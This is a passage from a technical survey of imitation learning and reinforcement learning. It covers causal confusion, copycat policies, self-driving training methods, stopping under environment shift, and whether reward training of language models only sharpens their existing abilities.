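Quadratic growth requires a task that gives reward along the way, mistakes the agent cannot undo, and an error rate that does not fall as the task gets longer. The last requirement is the most useful to check, which a developer can do by adding demonstrations and seeing whether the learner's error rate keeps falling. If it levels off well above zero, the learner probably lacks something the expert had, and more recordings of the same kind will help little. Better observations, a longer memory or an expert that is easier to copy may help more. If the learner does well on recorded states but badly in use, it needs data from states near the expert's path, collected either by adding noise while the expert is recorded or by having the expert correct the learner in the states it reaches.

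Language-model agents meet several of the conditions for horizon-free cloning by design. Their actions are tokens from a fixed list, the same parameters serve every step, and developers train them with the log loss. Because the tokens are discrete, the exponential result for continuous actions doesn't apply directly. The agents may not meet the condition that the model can reproduce the expert, because a person booking a flight may rely on a phone call or a preference that never appears in the text. All of these guarantees also assume that the agent faces the same task as the expert, so they don't apply when the website, the objects or the rules change.

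## Why demonstrations do not prepare an agent for new situations

An agent that perfectly copies a deterministic expert avoids compounding error, which begins with the agent's own mistake. It can still fail if the task has changed since the demonstrations were recorded, because the first state it meets may be one the expert never faced.

Suppose someone records an expert opening a lock on which the correct lever is red and labelled "open" at all 20 steps. "Pull the red lever", "pull the lever labelled 'open'" and "repeat the recorded sequence of As and Bs" all match the recording. A second lock has blue "open" levers and a new random sequence. The label rule opens this lock, the colour rule fails at step 1, and the memorised sequence has about a one-in-a-million chance of working. Recording the first lock another thousand times would not help a learner choose between the rules.

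The number of rules that match the recordings grows quickly with the number of situations the recordings leave out. If a task has 100 situations with two possible actions in each, and the recordings cover 80, then 2²⁰ rules, or about a million, agree with every recording. The network and the training procedure determine which of these rules the agent learns, because the recordings fit all of them equally well. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) points out that if an expert would visit entirely different states in a new environment, even unlimited demonstrations from the old one cannot determine what the expert would do in the new one.

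### False cues

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a network that learns to drive from pictures that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In nearly every recorded frame in which the driver is braking, the light is already on, so "brake when the light is on" predicts the driver's actions almost perfectly. When the network drives, however, the light stays off until it brakes, and it doesn't brake until the light comes on. If the dashboard is masked, the network has to learn from the pedestrian in the road instead, and it drives well. *Causal confusion* means mistaking something that merely accompanies the expert's action for its cause.

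The brake light is a borderline case of a new situation, because the road hasn't changed. But once the network takes over from the driver, the light no longer indicates a need to brake. More recordings of the same kind don't help, since the light and the need to brake go together in all of them. The example also shows why extra information can make a policy worse. Each additional input is another possible cue, and an effect of the expert's action can be easier to read from a picture than its cause.

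De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding a misleading cue, the expert's previous action, to two control problems, MountainCar and Hopper, and three Atari games. For each task, they trained one policy with the cue, shown as an extra number in the state or a symbol on the screen, and one without it. Both policies predicted the expert's actions in held-out recordings with almost no error. When the policies performed the tasks themselves, the one without the cue approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew. The one with the cue needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, it predicted the expert's held-out actions better than the other policy but scored worse.

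They also cite another team's driving test in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A policy given the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one without them, but it drove about half as far and needed more than twice as many interventions. It also had more collisions, though this difference is less certain because the counts varied so much.

To fix this, they find by experiment which inputs really cause the expert's actions. With n input variables, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. They train a single network for all of them by hiding a random subset of the inputs in each training example and telling the network which ones are hidden. They then run the network in the task with different subsets hidden, record the total reward of each episode, and use these totals to score each input. The final policy sees only the inputs with good scores. For Pong, they describe each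 screen with 30 numbers, which allows about a billion subsets, but scoring each input separately keeps the search short.

On MountainCar and Hopper, using reward to choose among policies that ignore different inputs closed most of the gap to a policy trained without the false cue within tens of episodes. An expert can replace the reward by labelling the states on which these policies disagree most, but this didn't work on the Atari games. The method needs each input to describe a separate feature of the situation, and blending MountainCar's inputs together made the results worse. The researchers had added all the false cues in these tests themselves.

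Later remedies also add information that the recordings lack. *GABRIL* (2025), for instance, uses data on where the human demonstrator was looking. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each form of causal confusion has so far needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works on another. The general remedy is to keep asking the expert what to do, as DAgger does, but this takes a lot of the expert's time.

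### Repeating the last action

A policy that sees two consecutive observations can often work out what the expert just did, even without a brake light. Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light and then drives for 30 seconds, making ten decisions a second. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action is right about 599 times out of 600. But when that policy controls the car, it never leaves the light, because its own previous action was always to wait.

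Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call this the *copycat problem*. They tested for it in six simulated robot tasks by training a small network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine. In every task, the network predicted the clone's actions more accurately than the expert's, with an error about 8 times smaller on Hopper and 38 times smaller on Humanoid. The more predictable clones also tended to earn less of the expert's reward, and some HalfCheetah clones never started to run.

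To keep the policy from copying the previous action, Wen and colleagues train a second network to recover that action from the policy's internal representation, and train the policy to prevent this. The second network also receives the next action as input, so the policy loses only the information about the previous action that doesn't help predict the next one. This improved results significantly without any interaction during training, but the researchers had to know in advance which cue was false.

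*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports a similar *inertia problem* in realistic simulated driving, where a policy that receives its own speed as input learns that a stopped car stays stopped. It also reports that more driving data can make a cloned policy worse. Most driving is uneventful, so examples of common behaviors can increase faster than examples of rare ones.

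### Learning to drive

ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University around 1990, learned from about five minutes of watching a person drive. As Pomerleau explains in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, the person stayed in the middle of the road, so the recordings never showed how to get back there. His program therefore shifted each camera image by up to 1.25 metres and rotated it by up to 6 degrees to create 14 extra views in which the van appeared to be off course. It then used simple geometry to calculate the steering that would correct each one.

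The extra views taught ALVINN to recover from its own errors, but they didn't prepare it for a changed road. On a dirt road with a ditch on the right, the network learned to steer mainly by the ditch. The van swerved from side to side on the drive back, when the ditch was on its left.

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, trained a driving network on about 60 days of human driving. The network could learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car was already slowing down, so they hid the car's past motion in half of the examples. They also moved the car up to half a metre off its recorded path, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and calculated a smooth path back. Some of these altered paths hit other cars or left the road. The recordings contained no collisions, so they added penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, and switched off the imitation loss in a random half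 of the examples.

Bansal and colleagues tested each version of the network in a simulator where the car responds to the network's decisions, with 20 variations of each scenario. Without the altered paths in its training data, the network never recovered from a bad starting position on a curve, while the final version always did. The final version hit a parked car in 10% of cases, while the others did so about half the time. Yet plain cloning predicted the human driver's path on ordinary recordings more accurately than the final version did. The researchers expected that the network would need to explore in simulation to handle rare situations and those with a lot of interaction between cars.

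Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, tried this at Waymo with more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco. Their training method, BC-SAC, maximises

E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] + λ · E[log π(a|s)]

The first average is over the policy's own simulated driving, and the second is over the human recordings. The reward R only penalises coming within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road, and λ sets the weight of imitation. Both terms guide the policy in familiar states, but it relies mainly on the reward in unfamiliar ones, so it can learn from situations that no human driver recorded.

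A separate model identified hard scenes by estimating how likely each ten-second segment was to end in a collision or near miss. The table shows the percentage of test segments in which the car collided or left the road, after training on the hardest 10% of segments. It also shows the distance the car covered on all segments as a percentage of the human driver's.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, all segments | Distance covered |
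|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.79 | 3.45 | 3.64 | 98 |
| Imitation with practice in the simulator (MGAIL) | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.45 | 97 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33 | 4.11 | 5.60 | 71 |
| Both combined (BC-SAC) | 2.59 | 2.01 | 2.81 | 88 |

On the hardest scenes, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than MGAIL and 55% less often than cloning. Across all segments, however, it failed slightly more often than MGAIL and covered less distance. The other cars in the simulator replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react, which may have inflated BC-SAC's failures. In a sample of 40 failures from each method, 15 of BC-SAC's and 6 of MGAIL's involved another car hitting the policy's car after it had departed from the recording.

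The choice of training data also made a large difference. On the hardest scenes, a policy cloned from the 400,000 hardest segments failed 5.79% of the time, while one cloned from 6.4 million ordinary segments failed 9.74% of the time.

According to *TerraTransfer* (2026), the standard way to train driving systems that map camera images directly to controls is now to imitate a large amount of human driving, then fine-tune on selected demonstrations or by reinforcement learning. Simulating realistic camera images for reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute. *DriveZero* (2026) and *OPTED* (2026) avoid much of this computation by first training a teacher that sees exact positions and maps instead of images, then using the teacher to train a policy that drives from cameras.

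Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes reinforcement learning in simulation, with a separate AI critic that looks for bad driving. Waymo's cars have driven far more miles by themselves than its human drivers recorded, so the company also trains on improved versions of the cars' mistakes. Waymo (2026) also generates scenes that its cars have never met, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that a vision-language model gives the driving system hints in situations far outside its training data, and that a separate safety system checks every planned path. These posts don't compare failure rates with and without each measure, so they don't show how much each one helps.

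In *OpenLongTail* (2026), fine-tuning a driving policy on generated scenes raised its average score on 53 rare events in a simulator from 0.534 to 0.748, close to the 0.764 it reached with real recordings from several cameras. Both the training scenes and the test were artificial, so the result depends on how realistic they were. The industry has no common way to measure realism. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that the self-driving company Waabi gives its simulator a realism score of 99.7% by its own method, while Waymo cites internal benchmarks.

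### How much variety is enough

One way to prepare an agent for new places is to record demonstrations in more places. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) measured how well this works for individual robot tasks, such as pouring water from a bottle into a mug or placing a computer mouse on its pad. People recorded demonstrations with a hand-held gripper in up to 32 places, each with a different object. The researchers tested policies trained on these demonstrations in eight new places with new objects of the same type, and scored each attempt from 0 to 1.

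The shortfall from a perfect score followed a power law in N, the number of place-object pairs:

1 − score ≈ β · N^(−α)

For the mouse task, the policy scored 0.933 with 32 pairs, and the fitted curve predicts 0.99 with 1,191. Together these figures correspond to an α of about 0.53, so halving the shortfall takes nearly four times as many places:

| Place-object pairs | Approximate score |
|---|---|
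| 32 | 0.93 |
| 64 | 0.95 |
| 128 | 0.97 |
| 1,191 | 0.99 |

Only the first row is a measurement. The study used just six data points for each fit and did not test the prediction for 1,191 pairs.

More demonstrations in the same places stopped improving the score at about 50 per pair of place and object, whether there were 8, 16 or 32 pairs. New places were harder to handle than new objects. With 16 or more places, recording several objects in each was no better than recording one.

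To test this recipe, the researchers collected 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places for two further tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. Collecting them took four people one afternoon, and the policies succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of attempts in new places. Success also depended on a vision network pretrained on other images. On the pouring task, the policy scored 0.90 with this network and 0.03 when the same network started from random parameters. The study covers only new places and new objects of a familiar type. An agent would need other data to carry out a new task.

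### Stopping when the recordings give no answer

An agent that can't know what the expert would do could at least stop. Goel and colleagues developed SeqRejectron, a method for doing this when the environment's dynamics have changed, as when a car trained on dry roads drives on ice. The learner has ordinary demonstrations from the old environment and recordings of the expert in the new one that show the states but not the actions.

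The method keeps every candidate policy that matches the demonstrations and picks one to act. It then uses the recordings from the new environment to pick a small group of *validators* from the others, choosing policies whose disagreement with the acting policy would be a sign of trouble there. The agent acts as long as all the validators would take the same action, and stops at the first disagreement. On the second lock, if the colour rule were acting and the label rule were a validator, the agent would stop before pulling a lever.

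For deterministic policies, Goel and colleagues prove that such an agent rarely stops in the old environment and, until it stops, does almost as well as the expert in the new one. The guarantee doesn't depend directly on the length of the task, but it requires a lot of data. With a million candidate policies and a 5% chance of failure, about 2.1 million recordings from each environment are enough to keep both the stopping rate and the loss (as a share of the highest possible cost) below 0.1. Foster and colleagues' bound for an unchanged environment requires about 1,400 demonstrations.

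In practice, the method worked with far less. Goel and colleagues trained clones on 30 demonstrations and then changed the environment, for example by making a pendulum 40% heavier or cutting a walking robot's motor torque to 40% of normal. When the agent stopped, the expert took over. The table shows how much of the gap this closed between the clone and the expert.

| Task | Share of the gap closed | Episodes stopped in the old environment |
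|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | 61% | 3.5% |
| BipedalWalker | 51% | 1.6% |

Randomly chosen validators did about as well except on the pendulum, so the choice of validators mattered less than the theory might suggest. The method also helps little when the change doesn't lead the clone into unfamiliar states. When the walking robot was shoved once at the start of an episode, the method closed none of the gap, because the later states looked like those in the demonstrations. The guarantee limits how often the agent stops in the old environment but not in the new one, where a large change can make it stop in almost every episode. The method also requires recordings of the expert in the new environment, which may not exist before the agent has to work there.

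## Starting reinforcement learning from a pretrained language model

Suppose a language model uses helpful labels on the levers to choose which ones to pull in the 20-step lock. If it gives the right lever a probability of 80% at every step, it opens the lock about once in 87 episodes, compared with once in a million for random pulls. The model therefore has log₂ 87, or about 6.4, bits to learn instead of the random agent's 20. The pass or fail result of each episode also provides more information, about 0.09 bits instead of 0.00002.

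Suppose one label is misleading, so that the model gives the right lever a probability of only 0.1% at that step and still 80% at the other 19. The average probability of a right pull only falls from 80% to 76%, but the first success takes about 800 times as many attempts on average.

| Probability of the right lever | Average over the 20 steps | Episodes until the first success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% at every step (random) | 50% | 1,048,576 |
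| 80% at every step | 80% | 87 |
| 76% at every step | 76% | 242 |
| 80% at 19 steps, 0.1% at one | 76% | 69,000 |
| 20% at every step (labels the wrong way round) | 20% | 95 trillion |

The chance of opening the lock is the product of 20 probabilities, so one tiny probability can make it very small even if the other 19 are high. A useful prior therefore has to leave some probability on every action the solution needs, which researchers call *coverage*. The agent also has to sample its levers, because always pulling the likelier one would open the lock at once under the 80% prior but would never open the lock with the misleading label.

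### What coverage buys

The coverage needed has an exact definition in Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*. They treat a whole response y to a prompt x as one action, which earns a reward between 0 and R_max. The aim is to maximise

J(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here J is the average reward, π_ref is the pretrained model, and KL measures how far the trained policy has moved away from it. The number β sets the penalty for moving. If π* is the best policy by this measure, the *coverage coefficient* is

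C = max π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

with the maximum over all prompts and responses. It is roughly the number of responses the pretrained model has to write before a good one turns up by chance. On the lock, with a whole sequence of levers as the response and a small β, C is about 87 for the 80% prior and 69,000 for the prior with the misleading label.

Foster and colleagues count two costs separately: the responses that the model writes and the responses that receive a reward. Common training methods reward whatever the model happens to write, so both costs are at least of the order of

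min{C, exp(R_max/β)}

The second term is an upper limit, because a strong penalty keeps even the best policy close to the pretrained model. With a maximum reward of 1, the limit is about 22,000 for β = 0.1 and 485 million for β = 0.05.

An algorithm can learn from far fewer rewards by choosing informative responses to score. If d known features of the prompt and response are enough to describe the best policy, an earlier method called XPO needs only about d²/ε² rewards to come within ε of it, whatever the coverage. But nobody knows how to run XPO efficiently. Foster and colleagues prove that every algorithm that learns about the model by sampling from it must draw at least the number of responses in the formula above. Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, needs few rewards, and its computation grows only polynomially with C. It uses extra samples from the pretrained model to narrow down the responses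 worth exploring. They also prove that changing only the training objective, as XPO does, cannot keep both the number of rewards and the amount of computation this low.

Good coverage therefore reduces the computation needed, while clever exploration reduces the number of rewards needed. This distinction is useful when rewards are expensive, such as when a person has to grade each answer. It is less useful for a web agent, which cannot generate an episode without the pages the website returns, so every sample also requires interacting with the website.

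The reduction in rewards needed also depends on the features. On the original lock, the agent learns almost nothing about the other sequences when one fails, and describing every possible lock exactly takes one feature per sequence, or about a million. Under further assumptions, including that the learner can return to earlier points in a response, Foster and colleagues replace coverage of whole sequences with coverage of single tokens. On the lock with the misleading label, that would reduce the coefficient from 69,000 to 1,000, because the agent could search for the one difficult lever separately.

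### The language model as the policy

The most direct way to use a language model is to make it the initial policy and train it by reward. Three systems from 2023 and 2024 established this approach in interactive environments, with models that are now small and dated:

- **GLAM** (Carta, Romac and colleagues, 2023) trained a language model on navigation tasks in a grid world described in text. It learned them in far fewer steps than agents without a pretrained model.
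- **TWOSOME** (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had the model score a list of permitted actions. Multiplying token probabilities penalises long descriptions: at 50% per token, a two-token action scores 25% and a four-token action 6%. The system corrected for length, and learned cooking and household tasks with fewer interactions than PPO.
- **LLaRP** (Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2024) froze the language model and trained only the layers that fed in camera images and read out a simulated robot's actions. It succeeded in 42% of 1,000 unseen tasks, 1.7 times the rate of the other learned policies.

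Long games with rare rewards are harder for this approach. In *PriorZero*, Xiong, Pu and colleagues (2026) compared several uses of a language model on Detective, a text adventure game. Prompting the model to choose actions gave low scores, and training it directly by reward did little better, which they attribute to noisy credit assignment. When a frozen model only encoded the text for another network, scores improved steadily but levelled off below those of their own system. They ran some of the failed variants only once, so the comparison is suggestive.

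### The language model as a guide

In their own system, PriorZero, a separate world model plans ahead by searching through possible actions, as MuZero does. The language model, which has 3 billion parameters, influences only the first action of each search:

P(a) = (1 − α) · π_WM(a) + α · π_LLM(a)

The two policies come from the world model and the language model, and α is 0.5. Deeper in the search, the states are the world model's internal numbers, so the language model has no text to read. Before scoring the actions, the language model writes a neutral description of the situation, which keeps it from choosing an action first and then justifying it.

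Mixing the policies limits the harm a bad prior can do, but it also weakens a good prior. Suppose the other policy still picks levers at random. With the bad prior, an equal mixture raises the probability of choosing the difficult lever on the lock from 0.1% to 25%, and the expected wait falls from 69,000 episodes to about 14,000. With the good prior, the mixture lowers the probability of choosing the correct lever at each step from 80% to 65%, and the expected wait rises from 87 episodes to about 5,500.

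Xiong and colleagues also train the language model, making 200 updates to it after every 2,000 updates to the world model. They use the world model's value estimates to assign credit to each action, so the language model doesn't have to learn from the final score alone.

PriorZero and UniZero, the same kind of planner without a language model, were compared on four text adventure games with three runs each. PriorZero reached high scores much earlier on Acorncourt and Omniquest. It also improved faster on Zork1, a long game with more than 50 possible actions per step, and finished with a higher score. On Detective, UniZero learned faster at first, but PriorZero overtook it later. On 18 tasks in a grid world, the two learned at about the same speed, with average final scores of 0.82 for PriorZero and 0.79 for UniZero. On one of those tasks, however, UniZero learned nothing and PriorZero reached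 0.96. The language model therefore saved interactions on some tasks, while on others it mainly raised the final score.

In one recorded game, for example, the agent kept entering a closet to the north and coming back out because the world model still favoured going north. The text said the hallway was to the west, and the language model put most of its probability on going west. The mixture of the two models got the agent out of the loop.

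Liu, Huang and Wu (2026), in *LaGO*, use the language model as a guide during the policy updates. They first fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on expert demonstrations so that it predicts the expert's next action from numerical states. They then freeze it and train a small policy, with about 57,000 parameters, by PPO with an extra term:

loss = PPO loss + β · (−log π(a_K|s))

The action a_K is the frozen model's suggestion in state s, and β here sets the weight given to that suggestion. For continuous actions, the extra term compares whole distributions. The small policy can depart from a suggestion when the reward favours a different action.

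With the same number of interactions, the guided policy succeeded more often than plain PPO on both groups of tasks:

| Tasks | Interactions | PPO | LaGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving balls into position (CLEVR-Robot), average | 1.5 million | 15.1% | 27.2% |
| Hardest unseen tasks in that group | 1.5 million | 0.7% | 14.0% |
| Robot arm manipulation (Meta-World), average | 20 million | 2.7% | 15.2% |
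| Hardest unseen tasks in that group | 20 million | 0.5% | 5.8% |

Much of this gain may come from the demonstrations, which plain PPO did not have. On the robot arm tasks, the frozen model alone also did better than the small policy it guided, so the method makes most sense when the large model is too slow or expensive to run. Liu and colleagues found that a 1.1-billion-parameter model gave worse guidance than the 7-billion one, and sometimes led to worse results than no guidance. This suggests that the pretrained model matters, although the two models differ in size as well as knowledge.

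### Proposing goals and writing rewards

Researchers can also use a language model to change the agent's reward instead of choosing its actions. In an early example, ELLM (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) described the agent's situation to a language model, prompted it to suggest goals, and rewarded the agent for reaching them. This gave the agent something to learn from before it found any reward in the game. In a Minecraft-like game, the agent tried a wider range of sensible behaviors, such as gathering materials and making tools, and it usually did as well or better when it later learned a specific task.

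In Eureka (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote the reward function as computer code. Eureka trained a policy with each of several candidate rewards, gave GPT-4 the results, and asked it for improved versions. The final rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. This approach supplies the partial credit that makes a task like the lock easy, but it doesn't reduce the total number of interactions, because every candidate reward needs its own training run. That many runs were practical only in a fast simulator.

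### How many attempts language models need

Without pretraining, a language model could not learn mathematics from pass/fail rewards, because it would almost never find a correct answer by chance. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 500 tokens. Pretraining makes success likely enough for reinforcement learning to start, but the model still needs hundreds of thousands of attempts.

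*Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces PREPO, a method meant to reduce this number. At each step, PREPO trains on a fifth of the candidate questions. It first selects those whose wording is most predictable to the model, then gradually shifts to the least predictable. The model tends to solve more of the predictable ones, so it earns more reward early on. PREPO also gives more weight to attempts in which the model was less certain of its next token. The table compares PREPO with training on a random fifth of the questions, using average percentage scores on math tests.

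| Starting model | Score before | Attempts, random questions | Score | Attempts, PREPO | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 | 716,000 | 34.4 | 304,000 | 35.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.2 | 3.0 million | 35.9 | 1.1 million | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.5 | 905,000 | 39.5 | 540,000 | 39.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.5 | 553,000 | 71.3 | 348,000 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8 | 266,000 | 30.6 | 115,000 | 36.6 |

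PREPO used between 37% and 63% fewer attempts. The scores for Qwen2.5-7B may be unreliable, because the paper lists the same four test results for random questions and, in another comparison, for PREPO without its weighting. One of the two is probably a copying error. The approximate number of attempts is still clear, and it is well above the 90,000 in the earlier experiment that adjusted only 13 parameters.

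The model needs fewer different questions than attempts. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) cites a finding that training on a single example recovers most of the improvement from a full data set. The model still has to attempt that example many times, so the finding reduces the work of writing questions much more than the computation needed to answer them. It also suggests that much of the improvement comes from abilities the model already has.

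### When the prior does not fit

A prior that is wrong about an environment may give the right action too little probability, or it may help at first and hinder learning later.

An overconfident prior is slow to correct even with partial credit. The gentle lock gives a point for each correct pull, but an agent that rarely pulls the right lever rarely sees that it earns a point. The average update towards that lever is p(1 − p), where p is the lever's current probability. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.001 when p is 0.1%, so learning starts 250 times more slowly in the second case.

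When Xiong and colleagues froze the language model in PriorZero, it still gave useful guidance early in training, particularly on Zork1. But the agent then levelled off at a lower score, and it did poorly even on the simpler Detective, because the frozen suggestions no longer matched what the agent needed. When the researchers instead updated the language model from the start, performance on Zork1 collapsed because the world model's value estimates were still mostly noise. The language model needed feedback from the environment, but only after that feedback became reliable.

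### When every attempt fails

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that with GRPO, as with the basic policy gradient, the model learns nothing from a question if every attempt at it fails. On the lock, a group of 16 attempts contains a success 17% of the time under the 80% prior, and 0.02% of the time with the misleading label. The model therefore tends to get the least signal from the questions it has most to learn from.

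More varied attempts make a success more likely. Ordinary sampling often produces the same approach many times, and *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) reports that five recurring solution strategies account for most of the promising alternatives that limited sampling misses. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, search for variety using the model's internal representations. They describe each response by a vector h, the average of the network's last-layer activations, and score its novelty as

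hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, with Σ = λI + Σⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ

where the sum runs over the responses chosen so far and λ is a small constant. The score is high when h points in a direction that the earlier responses do not cover.

They first tested the method without any training. The model wrote a large pool of answers, and the method chose which to check. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was more than 50% more efficient than random choice at finding a correct answer on each of four math and coding tests. In a test on protein sequences, where software did the checks instead of a laboratory, it found a plausible sequence after 6.7 checks on average, compared with 240 for random choice. Models that were weak to begin with gained nothing or did worse, as one would expect if their representations are poor.

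Choosing well among attempts cannot help if they all fail. Even a successful attempt is not always enough. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports that models fail to learn some examples even when they earn reward on them.

### Does reward training only sharpen the model?

If a model learns only from its own successes, reward training may do no more than make it repeat them more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by letting models try each question many times. Their measure, *pass@k*, is the share of questions with at least one correct answer in k attempts. For a question that the model answers correctly with probability p, it is

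1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a pretrained model solves one question 10% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 60% and 0%. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5.5% to 30%. If the model instead gets 256 attempts and needs only one to succeed, the pretrained model almost always solves the first question and solves the second 92% of the time, so it averages 96%, while the trained model averages 50%. Training has made the model much better in ordinary use, but it can no longer solve the second question.

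Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better at small k, but the pretrained models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one set of science problems, a pretrained 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily. The researchers read the pretrained model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest grade-school problems it had solved and found at least one sound derivation for 24, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions improved at every k.

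Later measurements mostly agree. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training a 14-billion-parameter model raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 math problems that a model got right only after training, and found that the same model before this training solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

Yang compared 20 publicly released models with the models they were trained from, and divided each improvement in pass@1 into three parts:

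- **Finishing:** the model gives an answer before it runs out of tokens.
- **Reliability:** the model is right more often when it does finish.
- **Reach:** the model solves problems that the original finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the problems where the reverse is true.

On physics problems, the average gains were 1.7 points from finishing, 2.6 from reliability and 0.3 from reach. The gain from reach was at most 2.1 points on any of the four sets of physics and math problems. Yang then checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model seemed to solve, and confirmed this for only five. Where the original model ran out of tokens, a larger token limit removed most of the difference without any training. All 20 models started from ones that already produced long chains of reasoning, and many had been trained on a stronger model's output, which may have left less to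 discover.

The main objection is that these experiments used familiar subjects and stopped too early. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) attributes this objection to the researchers behind ProRL, a recipe for longer training, who argue that a model can discover new solutions if it trains long enough on unfamiliar tasks. The evidence on longer training alone is mixed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports that 2,000 more steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30% to 41%. But in Yang's comparison, the physics gain of ProRL's second version came entirely from finishing answers within the token limit.

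Experiments with unfamiliar tasks provide stronger evidence that training can add abilities the pretrained model lacked. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write programs for a factory puzzle, in a notation they had invented. Before training, the model solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts each. Training with only a pass/fail reward failed because the model had no successes to learn from. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed, and later switched to pass/fail. For about 450 more steps, or roughly 350,000 attempts, the model succeeded less than 1% of the time. It then improved suddenly and eventually solved essentially all the problems.

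In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small network on an artificial language in which each step replaces a few letters according to a fixed rule, so they could inspect the new solutions directly. Some test problems took too many steps to fit into the allowed number of tokens, so the network had to find valid shortcuts that combine several steps. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained network solved nothing even in 1,024 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. Training the network only on its own successful attempts worked faster at first but then stalled, because the network copied the invalid steps that some of those attempts contained. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, also learns from failures, so it discouraged steps that were more common in failed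 attempts.

The test was repeated with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, using the task of simplifying logic circuits. The starting model rarely solved circuits that needed shortcuts, even in 1,024 attempts. After reward training, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each. It also used one kind of shortcut that training had never required.

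These results conflict with Yue and colleagues' findings less than they seem to. A solution absent from 1,024 attempts may still have a small probability, as it does on the lock with the misleading label, where 256 attempts succeed only 0.4% of the time. In both experiments, the model also had a way to earn its first rewards. Sun, Cao and colleagues gave partial credit, and Abdulsalam and colleagues trained their small network on a set of problems in which 60% were short enough to solve step by step.

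Other changes to training can also preserve or extend the range of problems a model can solve. Tuyls and colleagues added their novelty score to the reward, which prevented the usual loss in pass@k at large k. On one set of competition problems, their model solved as many in 80 attempts as an ordinary GRPO model did in 256. Cai and colleagues gave models a few worked solutions to problems just beyond their ability before each round of reward training. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the untrained models, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5.

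Reinforcement learning still depends on what the model saw in pretraining. When Abdulsalam and colleagues changed the pretraining data so that the network saw just as many simplifying steps but fewer in a row, it developed far fewer shortcuts. *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) reports that a model pretrained only on two separate operations scored 0% on tasks that combined them, and that reward training did not help. Reward training could help once the pretraining data included even a few combined tasks.

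The experiments in this dispute used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they cannot show how much the far larger reinforcement learning runs at the leading AI companies add to pretraining.

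## Whether pretrained models let imitation reach unseen situations

Recordings of a single lock with red levers labelled "open" fit three rules equally well: follow the colour, follow the label, or repeat the recorded sequence. A pretrained model may still choose the right rule for the next lock, because it has learned from text what "open" means. The argument for starting imitation from such a model is that it has already learned what objects, words and goals mean, so a few demonstrations only need to connect that knowledge to actions.

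Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of how this could work:

P(rule | recordings) ∝ P(recordings | rule) · P(rule)

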